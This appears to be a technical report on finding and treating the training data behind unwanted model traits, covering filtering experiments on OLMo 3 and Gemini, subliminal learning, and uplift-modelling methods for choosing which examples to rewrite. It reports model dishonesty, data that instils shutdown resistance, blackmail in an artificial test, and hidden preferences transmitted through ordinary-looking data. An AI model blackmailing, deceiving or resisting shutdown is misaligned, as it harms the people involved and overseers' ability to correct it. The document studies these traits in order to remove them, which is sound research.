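Sometimes one part of the training data contributes to an unwanted behavior. Anthropic found that a training component on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company left the component out of the next version. Reading the data is an unreliable way to find such a component. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but give a model an unexpected trait,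 such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets predicted a trait correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model reached 86%, which is still not accurate enough to replace retraining.

### Four checks

A group of examples is *necessary* for a trait if the trait weakens without the group. It is *sufficient* if adding the group to data that does not produce the trait makes the trait appear. Four checks test for one or the other:

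1. *Compare with random removal.* Remove the suspected group S and retrain. Then do the same with a random group R of equal size, ideally several times. The quantity of interest is Y(S removed) − Y(R removed). A comparison with the full dataset would give the ranking credit for the effect of simply having less data.
2. *Train on a narrow slice.* Fine-tune only on data with no apparent connection to the trait, such as coding problems. If the trait still appears, the examples outside the slice were not necessary.
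3. *Test the model before fine-tuning.* If the original model already shows the trait whenever it gives a proper answer, the fine-tuning data did not teach it.
4. *Add the suspects back.* Add the suspected examples to a slice that does not produce the trait. If the trait appears, and the same number of random examples does not produce it, the suspects are sufficient.

### Seven habits of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee applied these ideas in July 2026, with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda as supervisors. They started from OLMo 3 7B after *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more specialised text. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data that OLMo's developers used to make it a reasoning assistant. The sample kept the original proportions of coding, science and other categories.

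The researchers picked seven behaviours that differed between the midtrained and the fine-tuned model, and wrote 100 test questions for each. They scored every training example with a judge, a probe, activation similarity and EK-FAC, the four kinds of score described in the previous section. For each score, they removed the top 10% of examples and retrained, then did the same with the top 25% in a second round.

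For six of the seven behaviours, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. The most puzzling case is telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase, and only 1.2% contained the word "feeling", so a 10% cut was several times larger than needed to remove them all. But the retrained models used the phrase as often as before.

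One ranking seemed to succeed, since removing the examples that the probe had picked for references to ethical frameworks lowered that behaviour. But this training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, and the model scored like the midtrained one on the other behaviours too. Because a badly trained model can look well behaved, developers should measure the general quality of the answers as well as the trait.

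Rosser and Lee also removed examples in stages, ordered by the judge's scores for presenting both sides of a question. The behaviour declined as they removed more data, but it declined just as much when they removed random examples. Without the random comparison, the decline would have looked like evidence for the judge's ranking.

### Coding data and political opinions

More surprisingly, when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained model on coding problems alone, it became more likely to present both sides and to lean liberal in its political answers. Training on reasoning and science problems alone had similar effects. After narrow training, the model also used more bold formatting and validated feelings more often, though these effects were weaker. It did not refuse harmful requests more often.

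Refusal was also the only behaviour that filtering could reduce. To confirm the cause, the researchers added the quarter of the examples with the highest refusal scores to the coding data. The model began to refuse again, more often than a model trained on the full sample without the top 10%. The high-scoring examples therefore contribute to refusal in the full dataset and are enough to produce it when added to the coding data.

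The midtrained model was harder to test because its answers often strayed from the question. In a separate test, 14.5% of its answers were usable, compared with 49% for the researchers' fine-tuned model and 98% for the published OLMo 3 assistant. A trait can therefore seem rare in the midtrained model just because most of its answers are unusable.

Rosser and Lee corrected for this by starting the model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its own reasoning, and, separately, by counting only the usable answers. Both corrections brought the midtrained model's results closer to the fine-tuned model's.

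| Behaviour | Did targeted removal beat random removal? | Did it appear after training on code alone? | Gap between midtrained and fine-tuned model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting both sides | No | Yes | Little or none |
| Citing ethical frameworks | Only in the failed run | Yes | Little or none |
| Liberal political lean | No | Yes | Little or none |
| Answers friendly to China's government | No | Yes | Little or none |
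| Bold formatting | No | Yes, but weaker | Some |
| Validating feelings | No | Yes, but weaker | Some |
| Refusing harmful requests | Yes | No | Clear |

In another test, the researchers cut off an assistant's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. The model usually produced the behaviour, except for refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught. Filtering worked for only one of these two, so a developer may not be able to remove a trait by deleting examples, even when evidence suggests that fine-tuning taught it.

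OLMo's midtrained model already resembles an assistant because its developers deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in its 100 billion tokens of midtraining text (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some experiments starting from the version before midtraining, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. In tests on two behaviours, removal worked somewhat better than it had with the midtrained model, especially for validating feelings with a 10% cut. Training on a narrow slice also reproduced less of the assistant's behaviour. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from what the model learned before fine-tuning.

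### Removing every bold marker

Bold text is the easiest of the seven behaviours to find, because a search for double asterisks locates it. Rosser and Lee stripped these markers from the training data and kept the rest of each answer, but the share of the model's answers with bold text did not fall. This counts as a rewrite, so removing examples is not the only intervention that failed.

A reader tried to replicate the test with Claude's help and found that, contrary to the original result, removing bold from the right data did help. The reader believed that Rosser and Lee had changed only the coding data, although their own account describes removing the bold markers from the training data in general. The reader also questioned how much fine-tuning had increased the behaviour. In the original comparison, bold text appeared in 29% of answers before fine-tuning and 96% after. The reader found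 it in 69% of the midtrained model's answers after adding a chat template, the standard formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. The reader may have used different questions, and warned that the replication could contain subtle mistakes. Until someone publishes a full replication, the bold-text result is weak evidence about rewriting.

Readers also objected that the researchers' title was overstated. Rosser and Lee agreed that their work does not apply to filtering pretraining data, a method Rathi and Radford used to keep medical knowledge out of a model. The study is also limited by its short training on a small sample, which left half of the answers unusable. A fully trained assistant's habits might depend more on particular examples.

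### Bad scores or no responsible group?

When targeted removal fails, the scores may have missed the responsible examples. A *positive control* helps to rule this out. The researcher plants a cause in the data, then checks whether the same procedure finds it.

As a positive control, Rosser and Lee used the mixture of risky financial advice and harmless chats from the previous section. Removing examples by the judge's scores eliminated misalignment, as did removing exactly the planted examples, and removing them by the probe's scores nearly eliminated it. So their judge and probe can find a cause when there is one, but removal by their EK-FAC scores worked barely better than random removal even in this mixture.

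But this control was easier than the real task. The planted advice made up half of the data, and the researchers removed half. On the OLMo data, they didn't know how many examples were responsible, and they removed at most a quarter. A fairer control would plant the trait in a small share of the examples, as *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) does in its experiments on preference data.

Scoring is even harder when many documents teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time when one document taught each fact, but when 50 differently worded documents did, only 45% of them were among its top 50. Another influence method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Keyword matching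 did well in both cases because the invented names were distinctive. Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents when only a few tokens carry the fact. Using only the highest-scoring tokens, with a loss that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

With better scores, the search might therefore have found more in the OLMo data. Better scores could not explain the results from the narrow slices, though, because training on code alone involves no scores. If a model leans liberal after training only on coding problems, no group of political examples is necessary for that trait, however the examples are ranked.

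### Swapping answers in Gemini's training data

Engels and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had run into the same difficulty a month earlier and described it in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was the natural stage to examine because the team had found, in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, that Gemini models trained only up to that stage scored much like the finished models on a range of safety tests. The team did not extend this finding to other model families.

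The team studied three traits in Gemini. The first is *date confusion*, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026 when summarising documents from that year. The second is blackmailing someone in an artificial test. The third is negative emotion, which Gemini expresses when a user repeatedly says it is wrong.

To find the source of these traits, the team took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different teacher model. After training on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model still showed date confusion and blackmail. After training on the answers in OLMo's own dataset, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, it largely lost both. The prompts and the starting model were the same, so the difference must lie in the answers. With two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the trained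 model's scores also tended to rise and fall with the teacher's.

The team then changed the answers on small groups of prompts. For date confusion, it chose the 734 prompts (about 7% of the data) where either teacher's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it chose the 540 prompts (about 5%) where either teacher's answer involved role-play.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
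|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | OLMo answers | Present |
| OLMo answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini answers | Almost unchanged |

The same prompts can produce the trait or prevent it, depending on which model wrote the answers, but a developer who tried only the last of these changes would conclude that the selected examples don't matter. Without the date prompts, the model has to infer how to treat dates from Gemini's other answers, which apparently lead it to the same behavior. When the date prompts are kept with OLMo's answers, the model can imitate those instead. Epifano found a similar difference between rewriting and deleting bad medical advice.

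Swapping is also a better test than removal when the cause is spread across many examples, because a developer can replace any share of the answers, even all of them, without changing the prompts or shortening the training. But a successful swap alone does not prove that the original answers caused the trait, since the new answers might counteract something the model learned elsewhere. The reverse swap in the first row is therefore important, because it shows that Gemini's answers on those few prompts were enough to cause the trait.

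In random swaps, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. Apart from the date prompts, no group the team tried had more effect than expected for its size. Blackmail appeared at a lower share of Gemini answers, and almost every group affected it. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts about possibly harmful requests, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail score. A developer could therefore target date confusion quite precisely, but would have to deal with many groups that can each cause blackmail.

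These are preliminary results from an informal research update. OLMo's blackmail score is low partly because the model lacks ability and rarely notices the opportunity. That does not fully explain the result, since the Gemini model trained on OLMo's answers also had the lowest blackmail score in cases where it did notice. A reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test on Google's open Gemma models and found that they doubted the date only slightly more than a Qwen model did. If other model families share the trait, a developer has to test a replacement teacher for the trait before using that teacher's answers.

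### Which explanations the evidence weakens

The Google DeepMind team began with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails. The table lists them, along with what the experiments imply about each for date confusion and blackmail.

| Hypothesis | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild versions of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still open |
| The answers carry a hidden signal that works only between models with the same starting weights | Weakened: the traits passed between models with different starting weights |
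| Fine-tuning brings out a "Gemini" character that the model learned in pretraining | Weakened in its simple form: the three traits responded differently to the same changes |
| The model infers a character from all the fine-tuning answers, and the trait is part of it | Still open, with mild support from the random swaps |
| The prompts don't settle how to behave, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened: new answers to the same prompts changed the traits |
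| Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Weakened for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning data can remove it | Weakened: OLMo's answers largely removed it |

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to OLMo's, but changed little with the choice of teacher. A more likely cause here is the prompts themselves, or particular frustrated answers that occur only on Gemini's prompts. Pretraining also seems to play a part, because OLMo's base model expressed less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data.

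The remaining hypotheses imply different fixes. If the trait has redundant causes, like the two clusters of medical advice in the earlier example, treating all of them at once should work. If the trait comes from examples that show it only mildly, a stricter filter should help. For instance, a judge that removes every answer openly doubting the date might still leave dozens that call a 2026 event "hypothetical". Lowering the judge's threshold would remove these too, along with more harmless examples.

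Neither remedy helps if the trait belongs to a general assistant character. Training on almost any set of competent answers, including answers about code, would then make the model act as that character, with its political lean and habit of presenting both sides. Rosser and Lee favour this explanation for most of their seven behaviours. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It finds that directions for character traits, extracted from the activations of OLMo 3 and Apertus models early in pretraining, still change the behaviour of the finished assistants. This shows that models represent such traits long before fine-tuning, but not that coding data activates them. Measuring these directions before and after training on code could test that.

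### Hidden signals in ordinary answers

Rosser and Lee also consider the possibility that every example carries a faint trace of the trait. The best-known case is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls.

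*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and training on the teacher's answers shifts the student's the same way. Resetting the student's activations along the learned direction to their original values removed more than half of the acquired preference. Other researchers disagree about which parts of the data carry the signal. One account is that certain number tokens are linked to certain animal tokens. But the effect persists without the linked tokens, so a competing account is that the signal is in the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.

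Subliminal learning in its strict form is a poor explanation for the experiments above. Blank and colleagues found that it does not work between different models, since each represents traits differently. But OLMo's fine-tuning answers came from other model families, and Gemini 3 Flash picked up date confusion and blackmail from the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has different starting weights.

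This objection does not apply to the related effect in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), where a hidden preference passed between model families and survived filtering and paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn shared associations in pretraining between subtle patterns of wording and a subject. In an online discussion, one of them proposed that these patterns strengthen a persona that happens to have the preference. A member of Rosser and Lee's team suspected instead that each text slightly favours the subject, in a way that a real expert might recognise. Better judges could eventually find the examples if that is right, but probably not if the signal consists of many uninterpretable features.

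Researchers also disagree about whether a data-level defence can work. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies subliminal transfer and prevents it without harming performance on the task. Its tests cover eight new kinds of training task, and the strength of transfer varied widely. On summaries, for example, a preference for whales passed on almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. Success against subliminal learning does not show that a data-level defence would work against phantom transfer, which may have a different mechanism. Draganov and colleagues report a difficulty for the steering-vector account in particular. Answers generated by steering a teacher directly passed on a preference less effectively than answers from a teacher given a written instruction.

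### From test results to a treatment

Retraining took up most of the time and money in Rosser and Lee's project, so it makes sense to start by testing the original model with suitable formatting, which needs no training. The next check is one training run on an unrelated slice of the data. If the trait appears there as strongly as after full fine-tuning, the developer can skip ranking individual examples. Otherwise, it is worth comparing targeted removal with random removal, then trying a swap if removal fails. Each comparison needs several seeds if the expected effect is small.

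| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted removal beats random removal, and adding the examples back restores the trait | An identifiable group, as with refusal in OLMo 3 | Treat that group |
| Removal does little, but swapping the answers on a small group removes the trait | The group's answers matter, and other data fills the gap when they are missing | Rewrite or swap the answers in that group, and keep its prompts |
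| The trait changes steadily with the share of answers swapped at random, and no small group stands out | A property of the teacher's answers in general | Swap answers at scale, using a teacher without the trait |
| Unrelated slices bring out the trait, and the original model shows it in its usable answers | A general assistant character | Treat the whole dataset, for instance with an inoculation prompt, or change earlier training |
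| The trait changes with the prompts, but hardly with the teacher | Gaps or biases in the choice of prompts | Add prompts that cover the situation, with good answers |
| Targeted and random removal lower the trait equally, and answer quality falls too | Less training | Keep the amount of training fixed and repeat the test |
| The procedure misses a trait planted in a small share of the data | Weak scores or an insensitive test | Improve the scores or the test before drawing a conclusion |

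## Estimating which examples benefit from treatment

Once a developer has found a part of the data worth treating, the budget may still cover only some of its examples. Harm scores rank examples by how bad they are, and influence scores rank them by what would happen without them. An uplift model estimates how much effect treating each example would have. Field experiments with customers and students show how much a ranking by treatment effect can differ from one that ignores it.

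### High risk and high benefit

Companies that want to keep customers usually make offers to those most likely to leave. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested this practice with two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to the renewal message for some members, and a mobile phone operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up. Ascarza then used the customers' histories to estimate how much each offer changed their chance of leaving. The American Marketing Association reports that targeting the customers most sensitive to the offer reduced the share leaving by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting those at highest risk. In some cases, offers to the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

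Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that the comparison of the two targeting rules comes from simulations on the experiments' data. Neither company ran the rules side by side. The method is sound because random assignment ensures that the customers picked by either rule include some who got the offer and some who did not.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) makes a similar comparison with students at community colleges in New York, who must renew their federal financial aid application every year. In 2017, the university and the behavioural science organisation ideas42 sent a series of text and email reminders to a random half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed. Without the reminders, 37% of students applied by the priority deadline. The reminders raised this by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 0.6).

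Athey and colleagues then estimated how much of this gain the university would have kept if it had reminded only half of the students.

| Students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| The half least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| The half with the largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% (95% interval 60% to 77%) |
| The half with the largest effects according to a simpler model | 75% (95% interval 67% to 84%) |

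Reminding the students who seemed to need it most worked worse than reminding a random half. A text message apparently does little for someone who is far from applying, and it had less effect on students who had dropped out during the year. Reminding the students most likely to apply worked well, but the researchers learned this only from the experiment, and a different treatment could work better on the students least likely to apply.

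The simpler model in the last row assumes that a reminder shifts every student's log-odds of applying by the same amount:

logit P(apply) = α(x) + βt

Here logit p is log(p / (1 − p)), t is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the others, and α(x) comes from a student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder. The same shift in log-odds changes the chance of applying by different amounts. If β is 0.5, a reminder raises a 5% chance to 8%, a 50% chance to 62% and a 95% chance to 97%. The model therefore ranks students with a chance near 50% first. It did better than the more flexible causal forest because a student's chance of applying is easy to predict, while the effect of a reminder is small and noisy.

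### The T-, S- and X-learners

The most direct way to estimate uplift is to fit two ordinary prediction models, μ̂₁(x) to the treated customers and μ̂₀(x) to the untreated ones, and subtract:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, call this the T-learner, where T stands for "two". Its weakness is that each model is trained to predict the outcome, not the difference treatment makes. Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi (2017), in *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types*, note that this matters most when data is scarce or the uplift is much weaker than the other influences on the outcome, as it usually is in practice.

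Suppose a company has two equally large groups of customers and has phoned only a few people in each. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True renewal rate without a call | 20% | 60% |
| True renewal rate with a call | 24% | 72% |
| True uplift | +4 points | +12 points |
| Predicted rate without a call | 20% | 60% |
| Predicted rate with a call | 30% | 66% |
| Estimated uplift | +10 points | +6 points |

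The model for customers without a call has plenty of data and predicts both groups' renewal rates correctly. The model for customers with a call has little data, so its predictions are pulled a quarter of the way towards their average of 48%. It is off by only 6 points in each group and still correctly predicts that B renews far more often than A. But it overestimates the rate for A and underestimates the rate for B, so the company would phone group A first, even though a call raises the renewal rate three times as much in group B.

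The S-learner ("single") fits one model to all customers, with the treatment as an additional feature, and estimates uplift as μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0). Pooling the data helps if the treatment has no effect on most customers. But some methods drop features that predict little, and if they drop the treatment, the estimated uplift is zero for everyone.

Künzel and colleagues propose the X-learner, which has three steps:

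1. Fit μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ as in the T-learner.
2. Impute an effect for every customer. For treated customers, this is the actual outcome minus μ̂₀(x). For untreated customers, it is μ̂₁(x) minus the actual outcome.
3. Fit a model τ̂₁(x) to the imputed effects of treated customers and a model τ̂₀(x) to those of untreated customers. Combine them as g(x) τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) τ̂₁(x), where g(x) is the share of customers with features x who got the treatment.

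In the example, the imputed effects for customers with a call average 4 points in group A and 12 in group B. If a cautious model again pulls these a quarter of the way towards their average, it gives 5 and 11. For customers without a call, the imputed effects average 10 and 6, the same mistake as before. But if only a tenth of customers got a call, the estimates from customers without one have a weight of 0.1. The combined estimates are then 5.5 and 10.5, so the company would now phone group B first.

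None of the three learners was best in all the simulations by Künzel and colleagues. The S-learner did well when most effects were zero, and the T-learner did well when treated and untreated units followed entirely different patterns. They recommend the X-learner unless there is good reason to expect mostly zero effects. The choice matters less with enough data. In an experiment with 229,461 American voters, the S- and T-learners' estimates of the individual effects had a correlation of 0.99. The experiment tested a mailing that promised to tell neighbours whether the recipient had voted, which raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points. The average effect was largest for people who had voted in three of the five previous elections. There was some evidence that the mailing made a small number of people who had voted in only one of them less likely to vote.

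### Causal trees and forests

A decision tree splits units into smaller and smaller groups, using one question at a time, such as whether a student is over 25. An ordinary tree uses the questions that best separate high outcomes from low ones, while a causal tree uses those that best separate large treatment effects from small ones. The causal tree stops splitting when the groups reach a minimum size.

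A single tree depends heavily on chance, so Athey and colleagues grew a *causal forest* of 3,000 trees, each on a different random sample of students. To estimate the effect for one student, the program weights every other student by how often the two end up in the same group. The estimate is the weighted average outcome of students who got reminders minus that of students who did not.

If the forest used the same outcomes to choose the questions and to estimate the effects, a group that differed only by luck would look like a real finding. It therefore uses different students for each step, a precaution known as *honesty*.

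Radcliffe and Surry warn that the best variables for a conventional model, which predicts outcomes, are often not the best for an uplift model, which predicts the effect of treatment. Dividing the students by whether they were still enrolled separated large effects from small ones as well as the forest did when it split them into two groups of the same sizes. A developer choosing features of training examples should therefore not just reuse the features that identify bad answers.

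### Several treatments

With more than one treatment, the analyst needs to know which one is best for each kind of unit. The T-learner extends easily to this case, with one model for each treatment and one for no treatment, but so do its errors. Zhao and colleagues instead grow trees by choosing, at each step, the split that gains most from letting the two parts have different treatments. The value of a split is

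P(left) · maxₜ E[Y | left, t] + P(right) · maxₜ E[Y | right, t] − maxₜ E[Y | whole group, t]

This is the gain from choosing the best treatment for each part separately instead of one treatment for the whole group. Suppose 12% of customers click on version 1 of a company's email and 11.5% click on version 2. The company could split its customers into equal halves by age or by income.

| Split | Click rates in one half (version 1, version 2) | Click rates in the other half | Value of the split |
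|---|---|---|---|
| By age | 14%, 10% | 10%, 13% | 1.5 points |
| By income | 16%, 15.5% | 8%, 7.5% | 0 |

Income predicts clicks much better than age does, so an ordinary tree would split by income. But version 1 is better at both income levels, so knowing the income doesn't change which version to send. Splitting by age raises the average click rate to 13.5%.

Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate tends to favour treatments whose estimates are too high by chance. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by pulling the estimates for a small group towards those for the larger group it came from. If a small group has too little data on a treatment, they use the larger group's estimate instead.

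### Testing the estimates on new data

Uplift models can predict differences in treatment benefit that don't exist. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) applied 17 methods, including S-, T- and X-learners and causal forests, to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. They fitted the models to two thirds of the patients in a trial and tested them on the rest. Among the patients used for fitting, those with a predicted benefit did better with aspirin and those with predicted harm did worse, but this pattern disappeared among the remaining patients. None of the methods performed reliably, whether tested within one trial or across the two.

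The effect of aspirin may hardly depend on the characteristics that the trials recorded, such as age and blood pressure. But the models still predicted that aspirin helps some patients and harms others, and without the test a doctor might have acted on those predictions.

Athey and colleagues ran a similar test on the student data. They divided the students into ten groups, predicted the effects in each group using data from the other nine, and measured how much the actual effects rose with the predicted ones. A slope of 1 would mean the predicted differences were the right size, and a slope of 0 would mean they were noise. The slopes were between 0.55 and 0.79, and clearly above zero, so the effects of the reminders varied between students, but less than the forest predicted.

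### Which rewrites help most

Epifano provides some evidence on whether harm predicts benefit in training data. In the experiments described earlier, he rewrote a random selection of the bad medical answers. He also tried other ways of choosing the same number of examples:

| The 685 examples that he rewrote | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Random examples from the whole dataset, about half of them harmless | 25.7% |
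| Those with the highest influence scores, 159 of them harmless | 25.1% |
| Random bad answers | 24.8% |
| The most harmful answers, according to a judge model | 22.3% |

Rewriting 1,712 answers chosen with the judge lowered the rate by 3.5 points more than rewriting bad answers chosen at random, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 5.5. With the Gemma model, the advantage was 2.2 points. With bad financial advice, the rate was 0.7 points higher than with a random choice. Harm therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to benefit in the medical data, unlike risk in the student experiment, but it did not help with the financial data. These experiments compared only one ranking with random choice, so another ranking might do better.

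The influence scores did poorly here. Epifano tried to validate them by deleting groups of 685 examples, retraining the model without each group, and measuring how much less likely it became to give 71 misaligned answers. On ten groups, the best scoring method predicted the results with a rank correlation of 0.87. On 20 new groups, the correlation was −0.05. Six of the original ten groups were slices of an earlier influence ranking, whereas the new ones were random. Large random groups all contain similar amounts of bad advice, so there was little difference to predict, and even the true labels of the bad answers had a correlation of only 0.04. Validating a ranking requires groups that differ in some relevant way and were not used to choose the ranking.

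According to Epifano, predicting which rewrites will help most is an open problem. None of the fine-tuning studies above fits an uplift model to rewrites or inoculation prompts, so the design below is a proposal that combines methods other researchers have used for different purposes.

### Treating random groups in each run

The learners and forests above need a separate outcome for each unit, so they suit only local outcomes. For a global outcome such as the misalignment rate, each run supplies a single row of data:

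1. Divide the examples into groups by features that are known before training.
2. For each run, flip a coin for each group to decide whether to treat all of its examples.
3. Train the model and measure the outcome.
4. After R runs, regress the outcome on the assignment:

Y = b₀ + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_G a_G + error

Here a_g is 1 if the run treated group g and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b_g estimates the effect of treating that group, averaged over random treatment of the other groups. Dividing b_g by the number of examples in the group gives the average benefit per example, which the developer can compare with the cost of the treatment.

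Useful features might include topic, source, severity and how surprising the target is to the model. A judge can rate severity, and surprise can be measured as the original model's average loss on the target tokens. Unsurprising answers change the weights less, so treating them may achieve little, although training loss was a poor guide to influence in experiments by Paulo and colleagues. The regression would show whether surprise predicts the benefit of a rewrite better than it predicts influence.

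Five topics, two levels of severity and two levels of surprise make 20 groups. The developer can avoid estimating 20 separate effects by assuming that each feature adds a fixed amount to the benefit of treating an example. The resulting additive model has seven coefficients: one for a reference group, four for the other topics, one for severity and one for surprise. The assumption may be wrong, for instance if severity matters only for medical advice. But the student experiment shows that a simple model can do better than a flexible one when the effects are small. The additive model also predicts the benefit for new examples with the same features, which makes it an uplift model in the usual sense.

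To test several treatments, the developer randomly assigns each group of examples to a prompt, a rewrite, removal or no change, and estimates a separate coefficient for each treatment.

### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues (2022) used this kind of regression with removal as the treatment and single examples as the units. They trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers, each on a random subset of the training images. For a given test image, the regression's inputs were ones and zeros recording which training images a classifier had seen, and its output was how strongly that classifier favoured the correct label. They call the fitted regression a *datamodel*. Each coefficient estimates the effect of including one training image, so the estimated effect of removing that image is the same number with the opposite sign. A penalty in the regression sets most coefficients to zero,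 because most training images have little bearing on any one test image.

Training a language model takes much more compute than training a small image classifier, so the proposal above uses groups of examples instead of single examples. It also allows treatments other than removal. Like a datamodel, it assumes that the effects roughly add up. Epifano's results suggest that this is plausible for moderate amounts of rewriting. The misalignment rate fell by 5.4 points per thousand rewritten answers when he rewrote a tenth of the bad answers, by 5.3 when he rewrote a quarter and by 4.2 when he rewrote half. But he chose the answers at random, so these figures can't rule out strong interactions between particular topics. A developer who suspects such an interaction can add the product of the two groups' indicators to the regression.

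### How many runs it takes

If a coin flip decides whether to treat a group, about half of the R runs treat it. Let s be the standard deviation of the outcome between runs with the same assignment. The standard error of the group's effect is then

√(s² / (R/2) + s² / (R/2)) = 2s/√R

Each run treats some groups and leaves others untreated, so the same runs can be used to estimate the treatment's effect on every group. The formula holds if there are clearly more runs than groups and the assignments are balanced, meaning that no two groups tend to be treated together.

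To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be no larger than δ/2.8. This gives

R = (5.6 s/δ)²

Epifano's three runs on the original data had misalignment rates of 28.2%, 29.6% and 27.6%, so the standard deviation across runs, s, is about 1 percentage point. Detecting an effect of 1 percentage point takes about 34 runs.

The number of runs grows with the square of the number of groups. Rewriting 1,712 answers lowered the rate by 9 points in total. If we divide these answers into equal groups with equal effects that add up, we get the following figures:

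| Number of groups | Answers per group | Effect per group | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 190 | 1 point | 34 |
| 18 | 95 | 0.5 points | 130 |
| 90 | 19 | 0.1 points | 3,300 |
| 1,712 | 1 | 0.005 points | 1.2 million |

A developer therefore cannot use retraining to estimate the benefit of rewriting a single answer, and can realistically distinguish perhaps ten or twenty groups.

Targeting takes even more runs because it depends on the differences between groups. The difference between two estimated effects has twice the variance of either one, so detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 67 runs. The differences may also be smaller than the effects. Athey and colleagues' 2017 sample of over 25,000 students was large enough to measure the average effect precisely, but they still found it hard to estimate how the effect varied.

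Three runs are also too few to estimate s precisely. If the variation is roughly normal, the 95% interval for s is about 0.5 to 6.5 points, so detecting a 1-point effect could take from 9 to 1,300 runs. About ten runs on the original data would be a better start, since they would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

More answers per run may help as much as more runs. Each of Epifano's rates is based on 1,120 answers. If all of them were equally likely to be misaligned, sampling alone would give the rate a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The true figure is lower because some questions elicit misaligned answers much more often than others, but sampling could still account for much of s. Generating and judging another thousand answers usually takes much less compute than training another model.

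### Matched training and paired seeds

Every run should use the same number of updates, for the reasons given earlier. The number of target tokens matters too, since a rewrite that is twice as long gives the model twice as many tokens to learn from. In his experiments on repairing a model, Epifano matched the number of examples and updates exactly and kept the number of target tokens between 113,000 and 130,000.

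*Pairing* means using the same seed for two versions of the data and comparing the results within each pair. If a seed produces high misalignment with both versions, the difference between them is unaffected. In the proposed design, each seed could be used for two runs with opposite assignments, so the second run treats exactly the groups that the first left untreated.

It is unclear how much pairing helps. If runs were independent and had a standard deviation s of 1 point, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Epifano's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for the three differences between rewriting and the original data, but about 2.4 points for those between rewriting and deletion. Deleting examples changes which ones appear together in a batch, so the same seed may no longer produce similar runs.

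### Equivalence margins

A developer can use an *equivalence test* to identify groups to leave untreated. The developer decides in advance what range of effects counts as negligible. The usual form of the test, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), then checks separately that the effect is above the lower limit of that range and below the upper one. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is negligible, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a larger one.

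Epifano sorted his comparisons into three classes using 95% intervals. A result is directional if all three seeds agree on the sign and the difference is significant. It is equivalent if it is not directional and the whole interval lies within the margin. All other results are unresolved. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical answers changed the rate by −1.7 points, with an interval from −5.4 to +2.0. This result is unresolved because the interval is compatible with both no effect and a useful one. In the Gemma experiment, the change was −0.7 points, and the interval was narrow enough for the result to count as equivalent.

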